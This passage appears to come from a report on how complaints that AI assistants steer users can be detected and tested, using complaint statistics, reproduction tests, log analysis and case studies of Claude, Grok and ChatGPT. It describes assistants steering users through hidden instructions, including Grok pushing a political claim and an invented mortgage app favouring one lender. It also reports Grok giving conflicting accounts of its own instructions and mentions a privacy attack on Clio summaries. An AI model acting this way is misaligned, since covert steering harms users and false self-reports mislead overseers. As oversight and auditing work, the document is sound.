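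Qi and colleagues checked whether the signal still appeared in reports from health professionals. Deleting the lawyers' reports wouldn't have been enough, because some people recruited by law firms report as consumers or through a manufacturer. An AI company could similarly check whether a signal still appears in reports from people who used the report button during a conversation, or from countries where the viral post didn't spread.

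Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies have found that publicity affects signal detection less than people once thought. They suggest following the ratio over time. If omission complaints were already becoming more common before the post, publicity can't explain the whole rise.

### Categories, denominators and shared faults

A vague category can hide a signal even if nobody runs a campaign. Suppose the company's form has no code for omissions, so staff file them under "bias" together with complaints about politics, which make up a fifth of all reports on every version:

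New version: (30 + 200) ÷ 1,000 = 23%

Other versions: (60 + 1,200) ÷ 6,000 = 21%

PRR ≈ 1.1

The same 30 complaints no longer attract attention. Qi and colleagues had a comparable problem with the FDA's reports, because the standard vocabulary has a general term for osteonecrosis that covers both the jaw and other bones, and different drugs tend to cause the two conditions. They had to look for other clues in each report, such as a dental problem, and excluded 9,804 of 33,964 possible cases because they probably concerned the jaw. In a complaints database, the user's unedited words would allow a similar correction.

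The ratio also contains no *denominator*, meaning the number of people or conversations exposed. The company could add one from its own records. Suppose the new version has handled 3 million conversations and the others 6 million:

New version: 30 ÷ 3 million = 10 omission complaints per million conversations

Other versions: 60 ÷ 6 million = 10 per million

Users complain about omissions equally often on both versions. The PRR is 3 only because the new version attracts fewer complaints about everything else. Other faults in a release can also hide steering by lowering the PRR. If a login fault brought in another 1,000 complaints about the new version, omissions would fall to 1.5% of its reports and the PRR to 1.5, which is too low for the screen to flag.

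Disproportionality analysis is least useful for steering that affects every product alike. If all versions leave out cheaper lenders equally often, the PRR is 1, however many borrowers lose money. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a similar problem with cancer drugs, where one that damages the heart may look normal compared with the others because many of them also damage it. They warn against treating the lack of a signal as evidence of safety. Comparing one company's assistant with another's might not help either, since both may have learned from many of the same web pages. An investigator would need to compare the answers with an independent list of lenders.

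### Testing reports as they arrive

A company could run the screen every few months, but it should catch serious faults sooner than that. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that updates with each new report. The test looks for groups that send a larger share of the reports than their size would predict.

The analyst needs to know what share of users each group makes up, and then picks a factor, β. The test flags a group when there is strong evidence that its share of reports is more than β times its share of users. For example, if 20% of the people who ask the assistant about mortgages are first-time buyers and β is 1.75, the threshold for that group is 35% of reports.

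#### From reports to harm

First-time buyers might send many reports because the assistant harms them more often, or because they complain more readily, perhaps after a campaign. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define the *report-to-incidence ratio*, a group's reporting rate divided by its rate of actual harm. If 2,000 people suffer harm and the company receives 1,000 reports, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio can exceed 1 because false reports count too.

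The goal is to estimate the group's *relative risk*, its rate of harm divided by the rate among all users. Since the rate of harm equals the rate of reporting divided by the report-to-incidence ratio:

Relative risk = (group's reporting rate ÷ overall reporting rate) ÷ (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ overall ratio)

The first bracket equals the group's share of reports divided by its share of users. If the alarm is correct, this is at least β. The second bracket is unknown, so the analyst has to assume that it is no more than some number b. Therefore:

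Relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4. For example, suppose 100,000 people ask about mortgages, 20,000 of them first-time buyers. The assistant harms 2,000 people, and the company receives 1,000 reports, 350 of them from first-time buyers. That is 0.5 reports per person harmed, so the ratio for first-time buyers is at most 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625. The assistant must therefore have harmed at least 350 ÷ 0.625 = 560 first-time buyers. That is at least 2.8% of them, or 1.4 times the 2% rate among all users.

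Now suppose that a campaign has mobilised first-time buyers, so that their ratio could be three times the average:

Relative risk ≥ 1.75 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.58

First-time buyers might then be harmed more often than other users or much less often, so the alarm is not evidence of either. For the bound to exceed 1, β would have to exceed 3, and first-time buyers would have to send more than 60% of the reports.

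The weak point is b, which nobody can calculate from the reports, because that would require knowing how many people the assistant had actually harmed. Dai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the group's absolute rate of harm, but it needs even more assumptions:

Rate of harm ≥ (β − F) ÷ (T − F)

T is how often harmed members of the group report, and F is how often unharmed members do, each as a multiple of the average reporting rate among all users. In their example, β is 1.5, T is 2 and F is 1, so at least half the group has suffered harm. But F is unmeasured, and a modest increase to 1.4 would lower the bound to about 17%.

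#### Why checking repeatedly causes false alarms

An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst looks at the data once. Each further look raises that chance. With ten equally spaced looks, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and an analyst who never stops looking will eventually get one. A test that runs after every report therefore needs a stricter threshold.

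One of Dai and colleagues' tests works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that first-time buyers send more than 35% of the reports. With one possible stake, each report from a first-time buyer multiplies the money by 1.325, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.825. If the true share is exactly 35%, the money stays the same on average:

0.35 × 1.325 + 0.65 × 0.825 = 1

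A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1 in 100, however often the analyst checks. The guarantee still holds if the true share is below 35%, because the bets then lose money on average.

The test must also account for the number of groups. To monitor ten groups with a total false-alarm risk of 10%, the analyst allows each group 1% and raises an alarm when its money reaches £100. If first-time buyers send half the reports, the money typically grows by about 4.5% per report and reaches £100 after about 103 reports. Monitoring 100 groups would raise the threshold to £1,000, which would take only about 52 more reports to reach. The real test adjusts its stakes as reports arrive.

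### What the test found in vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues first tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order they arrived. In every run, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The table shows how many myocarditis reports the betting test needed and the date in 2021 when it would have raised the alarm.

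| β | Men aged 18 to 29 | Boys aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports (March 23) | 241 reports (May 8) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (March 28) | 259 reports (May 11) |
| 3.0 | 80 reports (April 5) | 302 reports (May 15) |

A faster test, whose error guarantee is only approximate, flagged the young men on February 22, after 34 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected group.

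The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew that myocarditis was the reaction to look for. They also compared each group's share of reports with its share of vaccinated people. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so the test could have flagged them even if the vaccine had been harmless. Existing vaccine monitoring usually avoids this problem by comparing reports with the normal rate of the illness.

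The reports in the mortgage test are more like complaints about an AI system, because some of them were unfounded. Dai and colleagues used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants whom three large US lenders had turned down. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had complained, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting and tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table gives averages for the betting test over 100 random orderings of the reports.

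| Who complains | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who was refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The "true relative risk" is that of the first group the test flagged. These groups had suffered more unfair refusals, even when most of the complaints came from people with poor finances. With that reporting pattern, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so the formula would have guaranteed a relative risk of only 0.44 (1.2 ÷ 2.7). The test often does better than the formula guarantees because the formula describes the worst case.

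When β was 1.6 and most complaints came from applicants with poor finances, the faster test stopped after an average of 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05. In the simulations, reporting depended only on an applicant's finances, so they don't show how the test would perform during an organised campaign.

Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which their method allows without starting again. Even with a low β, an AI company may struggle to collect enough reports. In the invented database, only 90 of 7,000 reports concerned omissions, so collecting 638 omission reports would take about 50,000 reports in total.

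### Watching for a change in what users write

Similar statistics can track a topic instead of a group. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Software sorted the posts into topics, and a sequential test checked whether a topic had become more common. The test would have flagged a rise in posts about using ChatGPT for therapy as early as October 29, 2024, about six months before the sycophantic update.

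The alert depended heavily on the categories. When the software used topics it had learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, the test never raised an alert about therapy, because those topics described later posts poorly. Monitoring more topics at once delayed a strong alert by only a few weeks. For a complaints desk, old codes that no longer fit are therefore a bigger concern than having too many codes.

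The researchers also knew in advance that therapy would turn out to matter. A test on posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time, and they doubt anyone would have thought that alert important. An increase in posts about therapy also isn't evidence of harm.

Dai and colleagues had no access to usage data, but they could compare some of their results with a published estimate. In the week after GPT-5's launch, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about it (30.5%) involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT, while the published estimate for such engagement is about 1.8% of usage. The researchers see this gap as some evidence of how much the change affected people. If people who use ChatGPT this way also made up 1.8% of all users, they would be overrepresented among the complaints about 17-fold. Even if they were ten times as ready to complain as everyone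 else, the bound would be 1.7. This evidence is fairly persuasive, though a percentage of usage isn't the same as a percentage of users.

### Comparisons that suit AI assistants

The groups in a sequential test can be things other than kinds of people. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest using batches of a medicine as the groups, to find a badly made batch. For an assistant, the equivalent of a batch is a version, a product or a random test group.

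| Comparison | Main weakness | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after an update | Something else may have changed at the same time | Anyone, if the company announces the update |
| Between products | Their users differ, and they may share a fault | A body that receives reports about several companies |
| Between random test groups | Few people in either group may complain | Only the company |

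The simplest approach is to compare complaints before and after an update. Dai, Garcia and colleagues did this and found that Reddit posts about therapy and companionship began to rise when GPT-4o was released. They don't claim that the model caused the rise, partly because ChatGPT had gained a memory feature the month before.

Patterns are harder to find when a company makes several changes close together. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces complaints about its coding assistant to three changes. On March 4, the company reduced how much the assistant reasoned by default. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the assistant lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the assistant's code worse. Each change affected different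 users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic says, it had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

A simple calculation shows how a fault like this gets lost. Suppose a change triples the share of omission complaints from 1% to 3%, but affects users who send only a tenth of the reports:

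0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.2%

Anyone comparing all reports with those from before the change would get a PRR of 1.2, well below the threshold. The company could separate out the affected users' reports and get a PRR of 3, but an outsider couldn't, because users don't know which settings or hidden instructions applied to them.

Comparing products can reveal a fault that one company has missed or ignored. The PRR compares shares of complaints, not totals, so it works well even when one product's users complain about everything. It works poorly when users ask about different things. If one product's users mostly ask about mortgages and another's mostly ask for help with code, the first will receive more complaints about missing lenders. Restricting the comparison to reports about financial questions would help. Even so, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using disproportionality to rank the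 safety of drugs, and the same caution should apply to assistants.

Random test groups avoid most of these problems. Suppose the company gives the new version to a million randomly chosen users, leaves another million on the old one, and receives 30 omission complaints from the first group and 10 from the second. The groups have the same known size and should contain similar numbers of first-time buyers, activists and people who complain often. A viral post about the assistant in general would reach both. If the versions were equally likely to attract complaints, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

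Companies already do some of this when they release updates gradually, and Anthropic promised more gradual rollouts after its three faults. Companies would need to record which version each complainant used and keep the old version running long enough for complaints to arrive. The borrower with the Harrow Lane mortgage took months to notice anything wrong, but a test of a new version may last only a week or two.

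## Testing whether the reported steering is real

A company can use complaint statistics to decide which version of the assistant or which group of users to examine first, but not to determine whether the assistant steers anyone. To find out, investigators turn the complaint into a testable claim, rebuild the conditions of the original conversation, repeat the question many times, and change one factor at a time. They then search the logs for similar cases before looking for the cause.

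### Turning the complaint into a testable claim

Nobody can test "Somebody is obviously paying for these recommendations" by asking the app about mortgages. The borrower's observation is easier to work with:

> When a user with this borrower's finances asks the app to suggest a lender, the app recommends Harrow Lane and doesn't mention any available loan that costs at least £25 a month less.

Investigators can count the answers that fit this description, and they know in advance what result would contradict it. They should record the £25 threshold before running any tests, because a company embarrassed by a £40 difference could otherwise raise the threshold to £50. The theory about payment needs other evidence, such as contracts.

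Complaints about tone take more work to test. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Diana (2025) gives a fixed writing prompt and scores GPT-4o's fiction from before and after about October 9 on seven qualities, such as "emotional layering". The total falls from 14 out of 14 to 4. The prompt is worth repeating, but Diana knew which passages were new when scoring them. A fairer test would shuffle many old and new passages and have someone score them without knowing which were which.

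### Rebuilding the conditions

The answers the borrower received depended on the model version, the app's hidden instructions, the app's stored memory of the borrower and the lenders' rates that day. They may also have depended on a test group the borrower was in or on a *router*, software that chooses which model answers each message. An investigator who opens a new account and asks about mortgages changes most of these conditions at once.

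Even a company's own staff can miss a real bug when they test under the wrong conditions. When users complained about Anthropic's coding assistant in spring 2026, one cause was a bug that erased the assistant's earlier reasoning. Anthropic says an experiment running only on its internal systems made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the assistant displayed its reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Developers using the same models through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so a test through that interface would have found nothing wrong.

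Companies need to keep old model versions and instructions long enough to rerun them when testing a complaint. Outsiders usually can't recreate all the original conditions, and should list the ones they couldn't match.

### Why one failed retry refutes nothing

If a fault appears in 5% of answers, a single retry will miss it 95% of the time. The probability of seeing it at least once in n independent tries, when it occurs at rate p, is:

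1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to at least 95% and solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| How often the behaviour occurs | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% of answers | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 59 tries produce no example, the investigator can use the same calculation to be reasonably confident that the behaviour occurs in less than about 5% of answers under those conditions. It could still occur in 2% of them, which would affect 4,000 of the 200,000 people a year who ask the app about mortgages.

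Each try needs a fresh conversation so that the tries are independent. Fifty-nine follow-up questions in one chat may all go to the same model, and the answers may all repeat the same early mistake.

Seeing the behaviour once proves little when it could also happen by chance. An assistant that picks at random among four equally good lenders will name Harrow Lane a quarter of the time. Investigators therefore have to compare rates across many answers. They need about 150 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 40%, and about 1,250 for a rise from 25% to 30%.

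### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose the company behind the mortgage app recreates the borrower's conversation and collects 200 answers under each of four conditions. The results are invented.

| Conditions | Answers that put Harrow Lane first |
|---|---|
| Everything as the borrower had it | 150 of 200 |
| Without the stored preference for a local branch | 142 of 200 |
| Without the app's hidden instruction | 58 of 200 |
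| Without either | 50 of 200 |

Removing the hidden instruction cuts the rate from 75% to 29%. Removing the stored preference changes it by an amount small enough to be chance. Staff then read the instruction, which tells the model to "prefer lenders whose rates load reliably". The app was steering borrowers, but the engineer who added the instruction had only wanted to avoid error messages, because the rate tool often failed for smaller lenders.

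The fourth row matters because two factors can combine to cause a problem. One of the three causes of the coding complaints in 2026 was an instruction to limit text between the assistant's actions to 25 words and final answers to 100. Anthropic tested it for weeks and saw no harm, but together with other changes to the instructions, it made the assistant's code worse. The company found this by removing lines from the instructions to measure each one's effect on a broader set of tests than before, one of which showed a 3% drop.

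#### Swapping names

Investigators who can't see or remove hidden instructions can still change the question. In a *paired prompt*, two versions of a request differ in one detail, such as the brand, the party or the user's identity. Betley and colleagues used this method in their "AI bubble" experiment.

For mortgages, an investigator could give the assistant four loan offers and rotate the lenders' names among them, so that Harrow Lane has the best rate in a quarter of the tests and the worst in another quarter. The investigator should also rotate the order of the offers, in case the assistant favours whichever comes first. If the name doesn't affect the choice, the assistant should choose Harrow Lane about 25% of the time.

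Salvi and colleagues used the same principle when they picked the sponsored books at random, so they had a baseline without having to decide which books were good.

Swapping the user's identity is the natural test for discrimination. An investigator could send the mortgage question with the same finances but a different surname, age or hint about politics. A different surname shouldn't change the answer, but some other differences would be legitimate, since first-time buyers can get some loans that other people can't.

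All these tests measure what the assistant does with the details in the prompt. Because the investigator has supplied all the offers, the tests can miss cases where the app's search tool never retrieves a particular lender.

### Measuring political slant

Investigators test for political steering by swapping the side a request takes and comparing the answers. *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same task from opposing political viewpoints, and a model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

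OpenAI had described a different method a month earlier, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It tests a model with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and scores each answer for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own and covering only one side where several are legitimate. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias.

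These numbers can't be compared with each other, or with the finding by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall that Americans saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted. One test measures equal treatment of opposing requests, another counts particular faults, and the survey measured how slanted the answers seemed to readers. Anthropic and OpenAI also designed their own tests and used their own models as graders, although Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5 and got similar ones.

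The deeper dispute is whether equal treatment is neutral. An assistant that argued equally well for and against a link between vaccines and autism would pass a paired test and misinform half its users. Correcting for this requires deciding which questions have settled answers, and partisans disagree about that too. A model could also write excellent essays for either side on request and still lean one way when asked an open question.

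A complaint desk can often test a complaint without deciding where the political middle lies. If a user says that an update made the assistant hostile to one party, staff can put the same questions to the old and new versions and measure the change. If the complaint is that the assistant has always leaned one way, staff need a standard of neutrality. They should publish the one they used and show how the verdict would change under another.

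### A checklist for what is missing

Raters who look at an answer and ask what it left out will tend to notice whatever they already care about. A checklist reduces this problem if people who know the subject write it before they see any answers. For the borrower's question, it might include:

- the cheapest available loan, or one within £25 a month of it;
- fees and early repayment charges as well as the interest rate;
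- any limit on which lenders the app covers;
- any way in which the borrower's stored preferences affected the list.

Raters then score a shuffled set of answers without knowing which version or product each came from. They should mark each item as missing, dismissed or fairly presented, because a yes-or-no score would miss discouraging caveats like those in the book experiment.

OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark for AI models, shows that checklists can work on a large scale. OpenAI had 262 doctors write criteria for 5,000 health conversations, including facts that a good answer should contain. Doctors disagree about treatment, but they have far more common ground than political opponents do.

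For a political question, both the checklist writers and the raters should include people with differing views. Suppose 12 people, six from each side, propose items for an answer about immigration and wages. Items that most people on each side consider essential go on the main list. Items that only one side wants go on a second list, and the investigator reports the two scores separately. Readers can then see how much of an alleged omission depends on the disputed items, though the two sides will still disagree about what belongs in the answer.

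Short answers leave out more of everything, so the total score can mislead. It is more useful to compare coverage of the two sides:

Tilt = share of side A's items covered − share of side B's items covered

An answer that covers three of ten items from each side is brief but has a tilt of zero. One that covers eight from one side and two from the other has a tilt of 60 percentage points. The checklist should contain items of similar importance from each side, or the tilt will reflect the choice of items rather than a slant in the answer.

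### Searching the logs with Clio

Tests on recreated conversations don't show how many real users got the same kind of answer. A company has to search its logs to find that out, which raises the problem of reading private chats.

Anthropic's tool Clio uses language models to do most of the reading of conversations. According to *Clio* (2024), the tool describes each conversation under several headings, such as the task the user wanted done. It then converts the descriptions under one heading into lists of numbers, which are close together when the descriptions have similar meanings, and a standard algorithm groups them into clusters. Analysts see a hierarchy of summaries, so they can start with a broad topic such as "writing assistance" and move to a narrower one, such as help with a dark comedy.

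Several steps protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which describes an attack for extracting private information from such summaries, explains that the first model has instructions to leave out personal details. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. Finally, a model grades each summary's privacy protection from 1 to 5.

Sharma and colleagues used Clio in their study of disempowerment, partly to group descriptions of similar behaviour. Anthropic also uses Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people give Claude.

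This process can miss rare faults. Suppose a fault affects 3,000 of 100 million conversations, and a company takes a random sample of 1 million. About 30 of the affected conversations will be in the sample. If a cluster needs at least 50 conversations to be visible, those 30 can't form their own. They will either be left out or end up inside a larger cluster about something else.

Summaries of conversation clusters can miss a subtle fault even when it is common. A cluster called "comparing mortgage lenders" could contain 10,000 conversations that all leave out the same cheap lender, and a summary of what people discussed would not reveal the omission. Sharma and colleagues also could analyse only one transcript at a time, so they would miss a pattern across several, such as the borrower's three matching recommendations.

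Clio is more useful when investigators know from a complaint what to look for. A company could have a model list every lender recommended in each mortgage conversation, then compare Harrow Lane's share of the recommendations with its share a year earlier. A rise from 9% to 40% in the week of an update would be strong evidence of a change, though not of its cause. Investigators should check the model's lists against some original transcripts from users who have consented.

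Users with many saved conversations can do something similar themselves. InfoQ (2026) describes how Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files from Anthropic's coding assistant, containing 234,760 tool calls. The assistant had become more likely to edit code without first researching the problem. Anthropic's explanation fits many of the symptoms Laurenzo found but doesn't confirm every claim in the analysis.

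### Looking for the cause

Investigators can often find the cause fastest by comparing the date when complaints began with a record of everything the company changed, including changes that seem unrelated to the model's answers. They can then reverse the most likely change and see whether the behaviour stops.

AI models can help search for the bug behind a complaint. After finding the bug that erased its coding assistant's reasoning, Anthropic gave two of its models the faulty code changes and the surrounding code to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. Human reviewers and automated tests had also missed it before release, and staff had taken more than a week to confirm the cause.

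Asking the assistant why it behaved as it did is a poor way to test whether the reported steering is real. The assistant may have no information about its instructions or routing, and it will usually give a plausible answer anyway.

### Claude's worse answers in summer 2025

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. The complaints were about quality, not steering, but they show that a fault can be real even when many attempts to reproduce it fail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem, which came from three overlapping faults, at first looked like normal variation.

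The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial condensed copy of Anthropic's technical account, reports that this affected about 0.8% of requests. At that rate, an investigator would have needed 373 independent tries for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. On August 29, a routine change to how the system spread its workload made the fault much more common. At the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, and 18 tries would have been enough.

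The second fault made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or write broken code. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular kind of chip, and sometimes made Claude discard the most probable next word. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

About 30% of people using Anthropic's coding assistant had at least one message go to the wrong server, so most users could truthfully say they had not seen the problem. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could have a consistently bad conversation that a colleague couldn't reproduce. On Google's cloud service, the misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, and a tester there would have needed about 750,000 requests to have a good chance of seeing it.

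In passages quoted in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025), Anthropic says its own tests missed the decline partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's change in workload.

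The users were right that Claude had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports speculation that Anthropic was limiting the model's performance or had quietly replaced it. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice posted during the incident, denied ever intentionally reducing quality because of demand and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate the bugs. Outsiders can't verify the denial, but an account of three specific faults with dates is better evidence than a denial alone. Users who blamed heavy demand were closer to the truth than they could have known, since a change in how Anthropic managed its workload had made the largest fault worse.

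### Grok's remarks about South Africa

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The phrase refers to an allegation that the country's white farmers are victims of genocide, which the South African government strongly denies. People had asked about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service.

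This fault was easy to reproduce because it was so common. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about South African farmers. She reasoned that somebody had probably given Grok an instruction, because chatbots usually vary their answers but Grok made nearly identical points whatever people asked (Newsday, 2025). The sudden start supports this, since a tendency learned in training would be more likely to appear with a new model.

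Late the next day, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had changed Grok's hidden instructions. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the xAI statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. Users were therefore right about the behaviour and its general cause. Many also suspected Musk, who had posted about the subject the day before. Gizmodo argues for this theory but concedes that it has no proof, and xAI did not name the person responsible in its statement.

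Grok's explanations of itself were no help, because they conflicted and anyone who started with a theory could have found a quotation to support it. Nolan and Smith (2025) report in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* that Grok told some users its creators had instructed it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok denied being programmed to promote the claim when CNBC asked.

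xAI promised to publish Grok's hidden instructions, prevent staff from changing them without review and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Publishing instructions makes it easier to test a complaint like this one, provided the published text is what the system actually uses. Three months earlier, xAI had also blamed an employee for an unapproved instruction that suppressed criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, so a desk receiving the first complaints in May had good reason to check the instructions first.

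### ChatGPT's switched models

In late September 2025, ChatGPT users, many of them paying subscribers, noticed that some answers came from a different model than the one they had selected. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one of them calling the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

OpenAI had given some notice on September 2, when its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where a user shows signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. After the complaints, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a broader test in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), saying the system might switch models for individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics".

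The best evidence came from Lex (2025), a pseudonymous user. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex examined 48 exchanges and the technical data attached to each answer, which included the name of the model that wrote it. Some answers came from "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model that OpenAI hadn't documented. Lex, who called the assistant Nexus, also compared two similar requests. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the model Lex had chosen, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model.

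The data are good evidence that the switch happened and that it could happen without any sign of distress. The comparison is weaker evidence of what triggered it, because the second request added both praise and a name, and earlier messages might have mattered too. Lex could have tested four versions of the request (with neither addition, only the praise, only the name, and both), running each many times in new conversations.

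Lex called the evidence "irrefutable" and accused OpenAI of inventing its justification afterwards. But OpenAI had published the safety rationale more than three weeks earlier. Other users thought the company was saving money. On the forum where Diana posted, one argued that GPT-5 was cheaper than GPT-4o, and another replied that prices also depend on competition. Neither had evidence of OpenAI's reasons. So users were right about the switching and how broadly it applied, but they hadn't shown that the safety explanation was false.

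At first, ChatGPT didn't notify users when it switched models, The Decoder reported. Turley said it would tell them which model was active if they asked. OpenAI later warned, on a help page quoted on the forum, that ChatGPT could be wrong about its own identity and that users should rely on the "Used GPT-5" label. An investigator who reruns a complaint on the model the user selected may therefore be testing the wrong one, though switching models isn't necessarily steering.

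Similar complaints have continued. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a forum user's exported data list GPT-5.5 as the selected model and GPT-5.4 as the one that answered every message. If the export is genuine, it would establish that the messages were rerouted, but not why. The user had waited four days for a specialist at OpenAI to follow up.

### Verdicts and replies

A desk needs more verdicts than "true" and "false", because the observation, the harm and the supposed cause can each have a different answer.

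| Verdict | When to use it | What to tell the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, cause known | The tilt appears in tests and stops when staff remove one factor | What caused it, when it began and ended, and what the company will do about any loss |
| Confirmed, cause unknown | The tilt appears, but nobody has found why | That the observation was right and the search continues |
| Accurate, but not steering | A stored preference, chance or a disclosed limit explains the answers | Which explanation applies, and how to change any setting involved |
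| Not reproduced | Tests under similar conditions find no tilt | How many tries staff made, and how common a fault they could have missed |
| Contradicted by the record | The transcript lists the cheaper lenders | Where in the conversation they appear |
| Untestable | The chats or the old version no longer exist | What is missing, and that staff will compare the report with later ones |

Staff shouldn't permanently close a case marked "not reproduced." If ten more borrowers write in, staff should run more tests under the conditions those borrowers describe. They can also act before reproducing a fault if the remedy takes little effort. In September 2025, Anthropic reversed the change behind the compiler fault for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though it hadn't been able to reproduce the problem on that model.

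The reply should address the reporter's theory separately and without ridicule. OpenAI's brief statement that a tool had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake corrected a conspiracy theory, but left people guessing how the mistake had happened. Staff should also claim only what they checked. If they searched the accounts and found no payment, they should write "we found no record of a payment" rather than "nobody paid", which may be inaccurate.

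A confirmed fault also affects people who never complained. The company should notify other users who got the same advice, especially if they can still cancel a loan or switch to another lender. In the invented Harrow Lane case, the borrower might receive this reply:

> You were right that our app kept recommending Harrow Lane and left out cheaper lenders. We had told it to prefer lenders whose rates loaded reliably, and this excluded several smaller ones. We have removed that instruction. We searched our accounts and contracts and found no record of any payment from Harrow Lane. We don't yet know whether you would have qualified for a cheaper loan. If you agree, an independent adviser will check this at our expense.

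## Who should run the reporting system

Whoever runs a complaints desk needs access to the conversations and the power to get faults fixed, and should have no reason to hope that complaints are wrong. No organisation meets all three requirements. The table compares four possible operators, though individual organisations will differ.

| Operator | Access to logs | Power to fix | Reason to ignore complaints | Users' trust | Exposure to political pressure |
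|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full for its own products, often partial for customers' apps | Can retrain the model or restore an old version | A confirmed fault costs money and invites lawsuits | Low among users whose complaints went nowhere | Moderate, since governments regulate it and buy from it |
| Business customer | Its own app's chats and instructions | Can change its instructions or switch models | May profit from the steering | Probably higher for a hospital than for a mortgage app | Low for most firms, high for public agencies |
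| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Can fine companies or order changes, within its powers | Many complaints may suggest it supervised badly | Varies with users' politics | High |
| Independent body | Only what users and companies hand over | None, beyond publicity and referrals | Little, unless companies control its funding | Potentially the highest | Lower, but funders can withdraw |

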